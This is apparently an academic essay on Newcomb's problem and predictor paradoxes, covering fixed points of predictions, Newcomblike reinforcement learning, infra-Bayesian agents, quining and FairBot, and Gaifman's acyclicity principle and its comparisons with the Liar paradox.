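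Even a contrary agent has such a fixed point if she reacts smoothly. For example, if *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the predictor can correctly announce 1/2.

There may be several fixed points, however. Suppose the agent draws three acts at random, each of them one-boxing with the announced probability *p*, and does what the majority of the draws indicate. She then takes one box with probability

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

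Subtracting *p* gives −*p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1), which is zero when *p* is 0, 1/2 or 1. The predictor can therefore correctly announce that she will certainly take both boxes, that she is equally likely to do either, or that she will certainly take one. If it starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces the guess with her response to it, the result depends on the first guess. A guess of 0.6 becomes 0.648, then about 0.716, and approaches 1, while any guess below 1/2 approaches 0. The continuity of *f* guarantees that a correct announcement exists, but the problem's description must still specify which one the predictor makes.

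Continuity is also a strong assumption about a single agent. If she does not randomize, *f*(*p*) is always 0 or 1, so it can be continuous only if she ignores the announcement. Suppose she takes one box when *p* is below 1/2 and both boxes otherwise. Then no announcement is correct. Forecasts for groups have the same difficulty, because an electorate has a whole number of voters and its response changes in steps. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) offers a refutation, on other grounds, of Simon's use of the theorem. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

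One way to restore a fixed point is to let the predictor randomize where the agent's response jumps. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold, but it may answer at random if the probability equals the threshold. Suppose the agent queries whether she will take one box with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer indicates. The oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so she takes one box with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed. A single oracle can meet these conditions for all such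 programs at once, but more than one such oracle can exist, so the problem of selecting among them remains.

A predictor may also have no reason to announce a fixed point. Forecasters are often scored with a "proper scoring rule", which gives them the best expected score for reporting their true probability, provided the report does not affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, another online post, considers forecasts that do affect the outcome. A commenter on the post explains that a predictor can then improve its score either by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable.

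A small example shows how these aims conflict. Suppose that when the predictor announces probability *p* of one-boxing, the agent one-boxes with probability *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p*. Let the penalty be the squared difference between *p* and the result, counting one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. The only fixed point is 2/3, where the expected penalty is about 0.222. If the predictor announces 1 instead, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the expected penalty falls to its minimum, 0.2. A predictor that only minimizes its expected penalty will therefore announce 1, even though the correct probability is then 0.8.

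### Games that take the policy as an input

Several researchers have defined decision problems so that the environment can depend on the agent's policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes problems in which parts of the environment, called dependants, have policies of their own. For each dependant, a function *F* maps the agent's policy to the dependant's. In Newcomb's problem the dependant could be a simulation of the agent, in which case *F* returns the agent's policy unchanged. The definition requires the process to end with probability 1 from every starting state, whatever policies the dependants follow. The agent's policy cannot vary with the state she is in, so this format suits predictions she can't see better than predictions she can.

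*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) allows the policy to vary with the state. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and the state and her act determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In the paper's "Newcomblike decision process", these probabilities can also depend on her whole policy, including what it prescribes in states she never reaches. The model can therefore represent a predictor that examines how she would respond to a full box.

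In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 units of reward and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. A policy takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, and that box is full with the same probability. Under any given policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more on average than taking one. But the average reward of the policy is 10*p* + 5 × (1 − *p*), or 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when *p* = 1, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

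Bell and colleagues show that a best policy always exists if the probabilities and rewards depend continuously on the policy. The best policy may be to choose at random. In their version of Death in Damascus, where survival is worth 10, either fixed choice earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average. If the probabilities or rewards jump as the policy changes, there may be no best policy, as with the predictor that fills the box unless *q* is exactly 1. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic, because even a predictor with access to the agent's code can usually only estimate the agent's action probabilities by sampling.

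They also study "ratifiable" policies, in which every act the policy uses is among the best available, given that the environment has responded to that policy. Such a policy is another kind of fixed point, because an agent who looks for the best act against a predictor that expects her policy has no reason to change it. Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, and some have several. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5, while the best policy earns 10.

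This matters for common learning methods in which the agent estimates the value of each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if the estimates become accurate, such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem it therefore cannot settle on one-boxing. In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is to flip a fair coin, and an agent that nearly always takes whichever act currently has the highest estimate never settles on a policy. So an agent that assigns values to acts instead of policies can fail to learn the best policy, even when the problem is well posed and has one.

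### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents who cannot assign a probability to everything they are unsure about. Such an agent considers a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by its worst result under any of them. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, each hypothesis is a policy that a perfect predictor might have forecast. If the agent does something the forecast policy would not do, the history stops, and its probability is removed from the calculation to represent a contradiction.

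The agent wants to minimize her loss, which is never below 0, so a history that has dropped out adds nothing to it. In the standard problem, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. If she takes one box, the hypothesis that the predictor forecast one-boxing gives a loss of 0 and the other hypothesis is contradictory, so her worst loss is 0. If she takes both, the only consistent hypothesis is that the predictor forecast two-boxing, which gives a loss of 1. She therefore takes one box, without having to decide whether her choice affects the past.

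The method fails in the transparent version where the predictor examines the response to a full box. Suppose the agent's policy is to do as predicted, and consider the hypothesis that the predictor forecast "always two-box". The box is then empty and she takes both, as the forecast policy would. The two policies differ only in their response to a full box, which she does not see, so her action does not contradict the hypothesis. Her worst result is therefore $1,000, the same as if she always took both boxes. The method treats the two policies as equally good, although the actual problem pays $1,000,000 for doing as predicted and $1,000 for always two-boxing.

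A little noise fixes this if the game is repeated and the predictor fills the box with a small probability ε even when it forecasts that the agent would take both. Under the false hypothesis, she now sometimes sees a full box, takes only that box, and contradicts the forecast. Without the noise, she would never see a full box in that case, so she could not contradict the forecast. The probability that no contradiction has appeared after *n* rounds is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this is about 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. With enough rounds, doing as predicted becomes the best policy by this method too.

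Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of such an agent for simple games without changing states. In their Newcomb test the transparent box holds $1 and the prize is $10, so the payoffs are $10 or $0 for one box and $11 or $1 for both. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

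(2α − 1) × *p* + (1 − α).

The average payoff is 10 times this probability plus (1 − *p*), so increasing *p* raises it if α is above 0.55 and lowers it if below. The agent compared candidate values of *p*, and the researchers averaged its results over 1,000 episodes. The agent took one box when α was above the threshold and both boxes when it was below, and earned the best possible average each time.

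This is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on the policy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. It also had no uncertainty that called for considering the worst case. Any agent that computed the average payoff of each policy from the same information would have made the same choices. An accuracy of α = 1 also means only that the predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes, not necessarily on the same occasions. If the agent flips a fair coin, this predictor is right half the time, as on the account where it learns only a sample act.

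The worst-case rule did make a difference in a game without a predictor. Aryal and colleagues offered agents two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, choosing the option with the higher probability sometimes also subtracted 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially believed only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its reward. Its median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs.

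The agent also played well in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, but it does not see a prediction before it acts in any of these games. The implementation does not yet handle decisions with several steps, so the agent has not played Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for which the theory needs noise and repetition.

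## How a description can refer to the agent inside it

Several of these models take the agent's whole policy as an input. An agent who uses such a model to decide what to do is reasoning from a description that includes her. Writers on predictor problems often call this "self-reference", but the word covers at least three different things:

- The description of the predictor mentions the agent.
- The agent has beliefs about the predictor's forecast of her.
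- The agent's reasoning refers to that same reasoning, for example when she uses a conclusion about how her deliberation will end as one of its premises.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the predictor forecasts her choice. She can calculate the expected payoff of each act from the predictor's rule and accuracy, without reasoning about her own reasoning.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, disagrees. He draws the problem as a game tree in which the agent moves first and the "demon", his name for the predictor, moves second without seeing her move. To find her best move, she must consider the demon's decision. But the demon is reflecting on the same tree, including the point where she now stands, so the tree contains a copy of itself. This fairly describes an agent who tries to reproduce the demon's thinking. She can also treat the demon as a rule that matches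 forecasts to choices, in which case she doesn't need to retrace how it reaches its forecasts.

### Sentences about themselves

A result called the diagonal lemma makes self-reference exact for sentences. Take any theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, and any property *F* that its language can express. There is then a sentence *S* for which the theory proves

*S* ↔ *F*(⌜*S*⌝),

where ⌜*S*⌝ is a number that stands for *S*. Kurt Gödel used an instance of the lemma in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems. The construction has four steps.

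1. Give every formula a code number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers.
2. Take a formula with a blank in it, such as "*x* is even", and write the formula's own code number in the blank. The result is the formula's "diagonalization". Let *d*(*n*) be the code number of the diagonalization of formula number *n*. A computer could calculate *d*, so arithmetic can express it.
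3. Let *G* be the formula *F*(*d*(*x*)), and let *g* be its code number.
4. Let *S* be the diagonalization of *G*, which is *F*(*d*(*g*)). By definition, *d*(*g*) is the code number of *S* itself. So *S* is true exactly if *S* has the property *F*.

English allows the same trick: "contains a verb when it follows its own quotation" contains a verb when it follows its own quotation. That sentence is finite and describes itself without using the word "this".

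Leitgeb points out that the equivalence does not by itself show that *S* refers to itself in a strict sense. For predictor problems the equivalence is enough, because *S* and *F*(⌜*S*⌝) are true in the same models of the theory. If *F* is "is not true", *S* is a version of the Liar.

### Programs that contain their own text

Stephen Kleene proved a counterpart for programs, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computation *P*(*x*, *y*) that takes a program's text *x* and another input *y*, there is a program with text *q* that returns *P*(*q*, *y*) when given *y*. So a programmer can always write "let *me* be the text of this program" and then use *me* in a calculation.

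The following line shows how. The instruction `fill` replaces the sign # in a text with a quoted copy of that text.

```
t = "t = # ; me = fill(t) ; use(me)" ; me = fill(t) ; use(me)
```

The quoted part is a template of the whole line with a gap where the template itself belongs. Filling the gap with the quoted template reproduces the line exactly. The program is only about twice as long as its template and does not contain an endless series of smaller copies.

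Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, informally call both techniques "quining". They study programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma once. One program, "CliqueBot", needs its own text because it cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It is safe from exploitation, but so narrow that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if they numbered formulas differently.

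In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, said that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself because it would enter a sort of infinite loop. The recursion theorem shows that a program can hold its own complete text. But if its first step is to run that text to the end, it starts a second copy, which starts a third, and no copy ever finishes.

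### A Newcomb world in five lines

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, an online post, turns Newcomb's problem into a program. In a slightly rearranged form, it runs:

```
function world():
    forecast = agent()
    box = 1000000 if forecast is "one box", otherwise 0
    act = agent()
    return box if act is "one box", otherwise box + 1000
```

The function `agent` has no random element and no memory, so it returns the same answer both times it is called. The predictor is therefore always right, although neither call affects the other. The two answers `agent` could return correspond to the two models of the three-letter theory, and once someone has written a particular `agent`, only one model remains.

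The function `world` takes no input. The post *Controlling Constant Programs* explains that in an ordinary control problem, the outcome depends explicitly on a variable the agent can set. Here the outcome is a constant that follows from the program's text, and the agent controls it only in the sense that the constant depends on what `agent` computes.

This program refers to the agent by name, and people in online discussions disagree about whether Newcomb's story does too. Some argue that the word "you" is such a name, since nobody tells the story by listing the neurons of a simulated brain and leaving the listener to recognize them as her own. Others have worked on worlds without such a name. A commenter on the post imagines a world that calls `agent1` for the forecast and `agent2` for the act, while the agent knows its own code as `agent3`. The agent can still choose as before if it can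 prove that the three programs are equivalent.

The first view seems right about the usual wording. But "you" then gives the listener an identification that an agent facing a real predictor might have to establish for itself. The word does not imply that the agent reasons about its own reasoning, since an `agent` that returns "one box" without any calculation still appears twice in the description.

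### The hidden regress

Maitzen and Wilson argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem because its description never ends. Their main argument runs as follows.

1. To face Newcomb's choice, the agent must believe that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction of how many boxes she will take. Without this belief she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, and the problem is trivial.
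2. A description of her circumstances must therefore include her belief that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take.
3. The phrase "how many boxes she will take" is incomplete, because it does not specify the circumstances in which she takes them. They must be those of Newcomb's choice, in which she has the belief from step 2.
4. Written out, she believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take *when she believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take*. The phrase has returned at the end and needs completing again, without limit.
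5. The only way to stop is to let the phrase simply mean "two boxes". But then she believes that the opaque box is empty, and two-boxing is trivially correct.

Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a full description would be infinitely long. They hold that this applies whatever the predictor's accuracy or method, and that a similar regress affects the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet only once. In that game, a rational player cooperates only if she believes the other will, so one player's payoff depends on what the other believes she believes, and so on.

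The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Maitzen and Wilson consider the answer that the prediction concerns "those circumstances", and reject it because we have not yet learned what those circumstances are. But a finite description can refer to itself without quoting itself in full. In a language with the necessary vocabulary, let *F*(*x*) be "the agent faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor has forecast what she will do in the circumstances that description *x* specifies". The diagonal lemma gives a finite sentence *D* that is equivalent to *F*(⌜*D*⌝), where ⌜*D*⌝ is the number that encodes *D*. We could start a regress by replacing that number with the text it encodes, and then replacing the number inside that text, but we do not have to.

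An even simpler device is an everyday phrase such as "the choice she makes at noon tomorrow", which picks out one event whatever she may believe at noon. Similarly, a bookmaker can quote odds on a match even when the players know those odds.

Slezak also replies to Maitzen and Wilson, whose regress he regards as a symptom of a familiar, "perfectly intelligible" circularity. They had compared Newcomb's problem to the Liar, which on one standard view only appears to mean something. Slezak objects that the Liar would cause no trouble if it were meaningless. He also claims that the choice itself is paradoxical in the same way as the Liar, but the diagonal lemma does not establish this.

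Maitzen and Wilson might answer that self-reference is easy to construct. They consider the objection that game theory already relies on a circular notion of rationality, in which player A is rational if she chooses the best strategy assuming B is rational, and vice versa. They reply that nobody could learn from this what "rational" means. They have a point, because a self-referring description may be finite and grammatical and still settle nothing, as the Truth-teller does. The lemma guarantees that *D* exists, but not that it fits exactly one situation, or any.

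We can check whether a program returns a result. The forecast in `world` is about what `agent` returns in a world that contains this same forecast, so step 4 should apply to it as well. Yet if `agent` simply returns "one box", `world` finishes after two short calls. The difficulty is that the computation can run forever, not that the description is too long.

### When each simulates the other

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent, and the agent decides by first running the predictor:

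```
function predictor():
    return agent()

function agent():
    forecast = predictor()
    return response(forecast)
```

Calling `agent` starts `predictor`, which starts `agent` again, and neither returns an answer. Counting steps also shows this. Let *a* and *p* be the number of steps that the agent and the predictor take. A step-by-step simulation takes at least as many steps as the original, plus at least one to start it. So *a* ≥ *p* + 1 and *p* ≥ *a* + 1, which together give *a* ≥ *a* + 2, and no finite number satisfies this.

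The agent never gets as far as evaluating `response`, so it makes no difference what `response` does, even if it returns "one box" for every forecast. As a set of sentences, this one-box version has exactly one model, in which the forecast and the act are both one-boxing, but the two programs cannot reach it. A problem can therefore have a unique consistent history that its programs fail to compute. Barasz and colleagues describe the same regress for programs that simulate each other in the prisoner's dilemma. They add that looking directly for fixed points is not a general algorithm, since there may be several or none.

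A time limit makes the programs stop, but it changes the problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing if it has not finished after 1,000 steps, while the agent can run for a million. The agent simulates all of the predictor's 1,000 steps, so its own run takes longer than the predictor can follow. The predictor reaches its limit and leaves the box empty. The agent learns this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the predictor's default were one-boxing, the same agent would find a full box, take both and get $1,001,000. The forecast now depends on a default that has nothing to do with the agent and is not part of Newcomb's story.

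### A predictor that proves

A predictor can look for a proof of what the agent will do instead of running it. A proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run, and the predictor can limit its search. Barasz and colleagues use this idea in FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. The diagonal lemma permits FairBot's definition to refer to FairBot itself. A version that checks every proof up to a fixed length always halts, even against itself. If the limit is high enough, a bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that two such programs cooperate with each other.

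FairBot also counts against the regress that Maitzen and Wilson found in the prisoner's dilemma. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, yet the program can be defined in a few lines.

The method assumes that the predictor's formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The agent may also need to know that the system is sound. The online post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two cases that differ in this respect. The cases use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and proves that PA is sound.

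In one case, the predictor searches PA for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent searches ZFC, up to a fixed length of proof, for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The agent's search is limited, so it always finishes, and PA can verify any finished run step by step. ZFC also proves that whatever PA proves about the agent is true. Together these facts give a short ZFC proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent cannot prove that either act pays $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

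In the other case, the two swap systems, so the predictor searches ZFC up to a fixed length and the agent searches PA without a limit. This agent is an idealization, because an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends. The predictor's search always finishes, and the agent can verify its result step by step. The agent therefore treats the forecast as fixed and concludes that taking both boxes adds $1,000. The predictor proves that the agent will reason this way and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. The post presents this as a problem in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent.

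A commenter replies that two-boxing might be right here, because PA does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent has no proven reason to trust the forecast. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay nothing rather than $1,000,000.

### An agent that does not simulate

The agent can also avoid the loop by not running anything that runs the agent. In the five-line world, it can replace both calls to `agent` with a fixed answer and run the resulting program. With "one box" in both places the result is 1,000,000, and with "both boxes" it is 1,000. Neither run calls `agent`, so both finish, and the agent returns "one box".

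This assumes that the agent can find every place where something computes its choice. That is easy in the five-line world, but a predictor may run a copy of the agent under another name, or a rewritten program that always gives the same answer. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they return the same result. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* can recognize some disguised copies. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, that a given act implies a given payoff, and such a proof can include a proof that the copy is equivalent to the agent.

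Replacing both calls also assumes that if the agent had chosen differently, the forecast would have matched that choice. A causal decision theorist would replace only the second call, which is the act. Running the first call would restart the loop, so she would treat the contents of the box as an unknown amount and therefore take both boxes.

In games between similar players, symmetry can replace simulation. *Timeless Decision Theory*, an online post about unsolved problems, describes players in the prisoner's dilemma who each want to cooperate only if the other would cooperate in return. A player can end the regress by expecting the other to reason the same way and reach the same conclusion, so she has to compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. The post leaves open whether there is a general method for cases in which many agents face unequal choices.

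Programs with little computing power can use simpler checks. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants looked for a piece of text that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it and otherwise defected. Filan doubts that this strategy quite makes sense, but thinks such checks can be better than nothing when a program cannot analyse its opponent in any depth.

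## Whether the choice is circular in the way the Liar sentence is

An agent can choose without simulating the predictor, so her calculation need not run forever. Her reasons may still be circular, because she bases her choice on what she thinks the predictor forecast, and the forecast is about that choice. Some philosophers conclude that Newcomb's problem is a disguised form of the Liar and has no right answer. Gaifman, who compared truth and rational choice in detail, thinks it does have a right answer.

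### A bonus for acting irrationally

Gaifman's counterpart to the Liar is a puzzle about Adam, who faces two boxes with $10 in each. He can take the left box or both boxes. Adam completely trusts Mr. Z, who reasons perfectly. Before Adam chooses, Mr. Z promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally.

Without the promise, taking both boxes is clearly rational. Adam therefore considers taking only the left box, as an irrational act that would bring him $110. But choosing $110 over $20 is rational, so this act does not earn the bonus. Taking both boxes now looks irrational, but the same reasoning rules it out as a way to earn the bonus. Whichever option he chooses to get the bonus, his reason for choosing it makes the choice rational, and he will wish he had chosen the other.

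Adam might conclude that he cannot earn the bonus, ignore the promise and take both boxes. But if that is the only rational choice, taking the left box is irrational, and the bonus seems to be available again. The Liar paradox returns in a similar way when we call the sentence neither true nor false. In Gaifman's solution, Adam cannot use the promise as a reason while he deliberates, so he should take both boxes for $20 and reason no further.

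The promise still has a meaning because Mr. Z can check, once Adam has acted, whether Adam acted irrationally. If Adam had taken the left box on a whim, he would have earned the $100. Gaifman therefore denies that the game is inconsistent. Lewis's story of a predictor who rewards whatever evidential decision theory (EDT) counts as irrational has no model, but Adam's story has one because people sometimes act against their own judgment of what is best.

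The difficulty does not depend on the vagueness of the word "irrational". The dissertation *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987) constructs three formal versions of a similar paradox, replacing "true" with "provable", "self-evident" and "justifiable". It concludes that some very plausible principles of rationality, which game theorists presuppose, are inconsistent when formulated naively.

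If Mr. Z instead promises the $100 for acting *rationally*, the case is the counterpart of the Truth-teller. Adam takes both boxes, expects $120 and gets it. The puzzle is that the bonus gives him no further reason to take both. If the second box is hard to open, he should not pay anyone $11 to open it, because it contains only $10. Paying would be irrational and would lose him the bonus.

### Advice from someone who also predicts the choice

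In Gaifman's next case, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 in interest. Cassandra, who knows them both, warns Eve that Clive will probably not repay her. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

In one version, Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right in at least 80% of five or more predictions. Otherwise she follows her feelings, which favour lending. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve lends the money, Cassandra's record improves to eight out of nine, or 89%, and Eve should have followed her warning. If Eve refuses, the record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, which is below the 80% threshold, so Eve should have lent the money.

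Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use an expert's advice to make a choice and also use that choice as evidence of the expert's reliability. She should ignore the prediction about herself, follow the warning about Clive and refuse the loan. Her refusal will count against Cassandra only in later decisions.

In the harmless counterpart, the prophet Jonah gives advice and predicts that the listener will take it. Taking the advice would improve Jonah's record as a prophet, which looks like another reason to take it. Gaifman excludes this reason too, even though it leads to no contradiction.

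### Reasons that refer to the choosing

These cases illustrate Gaifman's acyclicity principle. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to that option and the alternatives, but they may not refer in an essential way to her choosing. Gaifman makes an exception for choices that serve as signals to other people. For example, someone may go to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, because the friend will see that he chose to come.

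Gaifman also argues for the principle directly. If Mr. Z offers Adam $100 to do something, Adam can do it for the money. Suppose Mr. Z instead pays for the *choice* to do it and has a device that detects real intentions. Gaifman thinks it is incoherent to ask Adam to form an intention just for the sake of having it.

Two older theses follow from the principle. Isaac Levi held that an agent cannot know what she will choose while she is deliberating, because knowing would end the deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn held that she should not assign probabilities to her own choices. If she used such a probability as a reason, she would be referring to her own choosing, which the principle forbids.

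This restriction also affects what she can believe about the opaque box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, and the agent thinks the box is full with probability 0.9. Let *p* be her probability of taking one box. Then

0.9 = 0.99 × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*),

so *p* is about 0.91. Her estimate of what is in the box implies a forecast of her own choice. Gaifman therefore requires that if she judges her choice to have no bearing on some fact, she must treat the choice and the fact as probabilistically independent.

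People do seem to predict their own choices. Gaifman replies that many of these predictions are about something other than the choice. If I decide to toss a coin, I have already made my choice, and the probability of heads is about the coin. If a friend who calculates faster tells me which option my criteria favour, I can take her word, because I had already chosen those criteria. Someone who estimates how likely he is to accept a job is treating part of himself as another person, whose inclinations he has observed. Other philosophers, including James Joyce and Alan Hájek, have argued that an agent can both deliberate and predict her choice.

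The dispute matters more for causal decision theory than for evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT uses only probabilities *given* each act, so the agent does not need to know how likely she is to perform that act. In the Meta-Newcomb problem, the causal calculation after the message depended on *t*, the agent's probability of taking both boxes. If Levi and Spohn are right, she cannot use *t*, so she cannot do that calculation.

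### The crocodile's promise

An ancient paradox has led to an objection to Gaifman's principle. A crocodile has seized a baby and promises to return it if and only if the parents correctly predict what the crocodile will do. If they predict that it will return the baby, the crocodile keeps its promise whatever it does. If they predict that it will devour the baby, it cannot keep its promise, because devouring the baby would make the prediction correct and returning the baby would make it wrong.

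The philosopher Gerogiorgakis analysed this as a game and looked for its Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change given what the other does. IFLScience's *What logic and game theory says about the crocodile paradox* reports that, in the equilibrium, the parents predict the worst and the crocodile proves them right. The parents will not regret this prediction whatever the crocodile does, but proving them right obliges the crocodile to release the baby. Gerogiorgakis argues that the equilibrium choice is cyclic even though it complies with both Gaifman's and Spohn's principles, which makes the game a counterexample to Gaifman's solution.

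The example does suggest that a problem can be defective even when nobody violates the principle that agents may not use their own choosing as a reason. The parents do not have to think about their own choosing, because the circularity is in the crocodile's promise. After the gloomy prediction, no act can fulfil that promise, so the story fails the first test for a well-posed problem. But this does not justify abandoning the principle.

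### Why Gaifman takes one box

The principle seems to count against one-boxing, since "if I choose one box, the predictor will have foreseen it" refers to the agent's own choice. Gaifman rejects a similar argument in the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player reasons by symmetry that her identical twin will choose as she does. He considers the argument circular and points out that the player can continue the reasoning, since once she concludes that her twin will cooperate, she does better by defecting.

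He adds that similarity alone does not make choices depend on each other. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads equally often in the long run, but knowing how one lands does not help predict the other. The comparison suits players whose final choice is partly random, but not two copies of a deterministic program, whose answers always match.

Gaifman removes the circularity from Newcomb's problem by removing the predictor. He thinks a perfect predictor introduces a redundant cycle, because it makes a prediction of the choice a reason for making it. In his version, Eve knows only that some past event determined whether the opaque box is full. She has played many times and watched others play. Almost always, the opaque box was full when the player took only that box and empty when the player took both. She can reason from this record as she would from any other evidence, without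 mentioning a forecast of her choice.

Eve could still insist that her choice has no bearing on a past event. By Gaifman's principle, she would then have to treat the contents of the box as independent of her choice, however long the predictor's record, and take both boxes. Gaifman compares this to seeing a coin land tails in 90 of 100 tosses and still betting on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. He concludes that the contents are not independent of her choice, even though they lie in the past and she cannot understand how it makes a difference.

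He imagines a world in which people really play the game over tens of thousands of rounds, for $10,000 and an extra $10. He predicts that he and many people he knows would soon switch to taking one box, and suspects that Lewis would too.

The acyclicity principle does not favour either choice. It excludes only an agent who says that her choice has no bearing on the boxes' contents but takes one box because of the correlation. To reach one-boxing, Gaifman also counts the predictor's record as evidence that the choice does bear on the contents. A two-boxer can reply that only causal influence counts, and that the problem stipulates that there is none.

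Price and Liu (2018) question that last claim in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*. They argue that one might properly judge the causal facts in a Newcomb problem to be non-standard. If declining the $1,000 *causes* the predictor to have put the million in the box, CDT also recommends one-boxing.

### The claim that no choice is right

Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, makes the much more radical claim that the circumstances of the choice are "incoherent and logically impossible". He later put the argument into a formula. The following account combines the two versions.

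1. The agent's payoff depends on what the predictor has done, so she has to take its forecast into account.
2. The forecast in turn takes account of her deliberation and how it ends.
3. When she reasons about the predictor, she is therefore reasoning about her own reasoning. The predictor is only a mirror.
4. Self-reference alone is harmless, as the Truth-teller shows. A paradox also needs a negation.
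5. The temptation to take both boxes supplies the negation, because it is an attempt to outsmart the predictor by doing the opposite of what it forecast.
6. But the predictor forecasts whatever she chooses. She is therefore trying to choose the opposite of whatever she chooses, which has the form of the Liar.

To show this structure, Slezak describes a simpler game with two closed boxes, X and Y. The predictor puts a million dollars in the box that it expects the agent *not* to choose. The agent first thinks of taking X, but realizes that the predictor will have foreseen this and put the money in Y. She switches to Y, then realizes that it will have foreseen the switch, and so on. Slezak claims that Newcomb's problem has essentially the same form.

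Slezak counts several other philosophers as allies. Roy Sorensen wrote in 1987 of the "instability" of the choice. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory now known as EDT, had earlier called Newcomb's problem a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. Slezak reports that in 2004 Jeffrey gave up the view that it is a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared such problems to Escher's staircase, on which someone who keeps climbing returns to where he started. The group also includes Maitzen and Wilson, who argue that the problem contains a hidden regress.

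In 2002, Graham Priest identified a "rational dilemma", a case in which rationality requires each of two acts that the agent cannot perform together. We can construct such a case with a perfect predictor.

1. If one option is sure to pay more than the other, rationality requires the agent to take it.
2. One-boxing is sure to pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing is sure to pay $1,000, so rationality requires one-boxing.
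3. Let *c* be the amount in the opaque box. One-boxing is sure to pay *c* and two-boxing is sure to pay *c* + $1,000, so rationality requires two-boxing.
4. The agent cannot do both.

Step 3 favours two-boxing only if *c* is the same amount whether the agent takes one box or both. One-boxers reject comparing the acts that way, and two-boxers reject the comparison in step 2, so only someone who accepts both comparisons faces a dilemma.

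### Whether anything reverses the forecast

Slezak is right that a contradiction of the Liar's kind needs a negation. In a predictor problem, the negation would be an agent doing the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. We can check whether the payoffs give her an incentive to do this by holding the forecast fixed and comparing what each act pays.

| Forecast | Better act in Newcomb's problem | Better act in the game with X and Y |
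|---|---|---|
| One box, or X | Both boxes | Y |
| Both boxes, or Y | Both boxes | X |

In the game with X and Y, the better act is always the opposite of the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the better act is always to take both boxes, so a forecast of two-boxing is a fixed point and the resemblance to the Liar disappears.

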